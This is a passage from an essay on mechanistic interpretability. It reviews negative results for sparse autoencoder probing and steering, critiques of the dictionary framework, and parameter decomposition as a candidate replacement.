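Tests on language models have been similarly disappointing. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported using dictionaries to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. Probes on the dictionary's latents did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The team decided to give research on dictionaries a lower priority.

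Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" (2025), which compared probes on 113 classification tasks. They included difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels, in which a dictionary's ready-made concepts might have helped. Adding dictionary probes to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the choice of baseline matters. Dictionary probes that combined information from a whole text seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank once Kantamneni's group let the ordinary probes do something similar.

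The best-known negative result for steering comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which a model must follow an instruction while including a given concept, such as baseball. Another language model scores each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that leaves out the concept entirely gets 0. Dictionaries did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than editing activations.

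The latents' labels may have been part of the problem. *Steering LLMs?* chooses them differently, by comparing when each latent is active with the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It also sets the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas the original benchmark used one value for all. With these changes, dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, but still did not match prompting.

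This reply shows that the original benchmark underestimated what some latents can do. But it doesn't show that dictionaries can steer towards any concept a user might name, because the procedure kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags and discarded latents with little influence on the output. The procedure also needed labeled data, which dictionaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

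Kenny Peng and colleagues offer a different defense in "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts" (2025). If researchers already know the concept and have examples of it, a method trained on those examples should work better than a dictionary. A dictionary is more useful when they don't know what to look for, such as when they want to find out which properties of a headline attract readers. The negative results do not apply to this use, and a latent can suggest a good hypothesis even if it isn't a unit of the network.

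For the same reason, usefulness is weak evidence for or against the claim that latents match the network's units. A linear probe for Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights that training can fit to the task, so it could easily outperform a latent that corresponded exactly to one of the network's features. DeepMind's result even fits some of the posits about hidden structure. The probe on the original activations found a direction for harmful intent that the reconstruction had partly lost, as one would expect if the dictionary lacked a feature.

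### Complexity and crisis

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader criticism in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the human mind, which scientists rarely explain by starting from the smallest parts. In their view, any explanation of a huge model short enough for a person to understand would probably leave out most of what matters. They count DeepMind's change of priorities as another in a decade of disappointments, and recommend studying a network's high-level representations directly.

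Their argument is mainly about what people can understand, not whether a network has units. A network could consist of ten billion real features and still be incomprehensible. The approach they recommend also uses linear directions, since it often finds and edits a direction for a concept such as honesty. The history they describe is a reason to expect less from mechanistic interpretability, but it provides no test to distinguish a bad dictionary from a network without features.

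Lee Sharkey, whose research group develops an alternative to dictionaries, interprets the same problems using the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until anomalies, results it can't explain, build up into a crisis and a new paradigm replaces it. In "Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic" (2025), Sharkey argues that interpretability has already been through one such change. Researchers first tried to explain networks neuron by neuron, but found neurons with several unrelated meanings. Superposition and dictionaries replaced that approach, and they now face anomalies too, including reconstruction error, feature splitting and the difficulty of explaining attention.

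This describes the mood of the field well, but a list of anomalies can't show which premise is wrong, as with the anomalies in Uranus's orbit. Kuhn also thought scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to adopt, so the strength of Sharkey's case depends on the replacement.

### The rival and the four questions

The failed-recovery view predicts the error. It also predicts that dictionaries with low error can have the wrong directions, which the synthetic tests confirm for several designs, and that better reconstruction does not necessarily improve control, as Kendiukhov found. The no-units view makes few predictions. Its supporters might have expected linear probes to fail on the chess board, but the probes scored 0.98.

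The failed-recovery view has a mixed record of prediction. Researchers knew about absorption and feature splitting before anyone used them to argue against the framework as a whole. Kendiukhov registered his question in advance, but it was about whether dictionaries are useful. Plascencia's preregistered experiment allowed for recovery and merging, but the dictionaries did neither, which surprised both sides.

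The alternative and the hypothesis of hidden features sometimes lead to different predictions. If the latents that a wider dictionary adds are a product of training instead of rare features, they should differ between random starts or have effects that don't match their descriptions. Researchers would have to compare only these added latents, because common features could make the overall agreement look good.

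Korznikov's group suggest part of what would lead supporters of this alternative to drop it. A new dictionary design that clearly outperformed the partly random controls would be better evidence of real features. If it also recovered most features in synthetic data, without being told how many were active, it would largely refute the failed-recovery view. It is harder to say what would count against the no-units view, because its supporters can treat any successful latent as a convenient description, much as defenders of the dictionary framework can answer any failure by calling for a wider dictionary.

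### Parameter decomposition as a replacement

General relativity accounted quantitatively for Mercury's orbit without Vulcan and made new predictions. Parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations, is the most developed candidate for a similar role in interpretability.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

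$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

For an activation $x$, piece $c$ contributes $u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$. It reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. In the toy network, a piece that reads legal vocabulary along $(0, 1, 0)$ contributes nothing when the activation is $(3, 0, 0)$, which is purely French, so researchers could delete the piece for that token without changing the output.

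The method looks for pieces such that each input needs as few as possible and the rest can be deleted in any combination without changing the result. The last condition rules out some false explanations. Suppose two pieces judged unneeded contribute 10 and −10 to the same number. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the result by 10, so the network was relying on both. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried deletions at random and could overlook such pairs. The method from Bushnaq's group, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the most damaging deletions during training.

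They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the resulting pieces gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, were about as easy to interpret and showed less feature splitting. The method also works on attention, which attribution graphs usually freeze. The researchers found pieces that span several attention heads, including a pair that together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions.

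The edit is the most promising of these results because an account of the weights implies what should happen when someone changes them, and the edit could have failed. The work on attention also covers computation that the older framework had trouble describing. In Lakatos's terms, parameter decomposition shows some empirical progress.

The method does not yet match what general relativity did for Mercury. Einstein's formula had no adjustable parameters, while this method requires researchers to choose how much weight to give each of several training goals. It also doesn't give the size of a dictionary's error. It has its own residual, an extra component for each matrix that holds the difference between the matrix and the sum of its pieces. The model is tiny by current standards, and the comparisons come from the people who developed the method. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling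 the pieces a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

A successful replacement would also have to explain why dictionaries work as well as they do, just as general relativity explains why Newton's law is nearly right for most planets. Parameter decomposition suggests an explanation that researchers could test on the 67-million-parameter model. If the pieces it finds are the network's real units, the directions those pieces read should matter most to later computation. Researchers could list these directions before training several dictionaries on the same activations. The latents that appear in every dictionary should lie close to listed directions, and the errors that most damage the model's predictions should lie along listed directions that the dictionaries missed.
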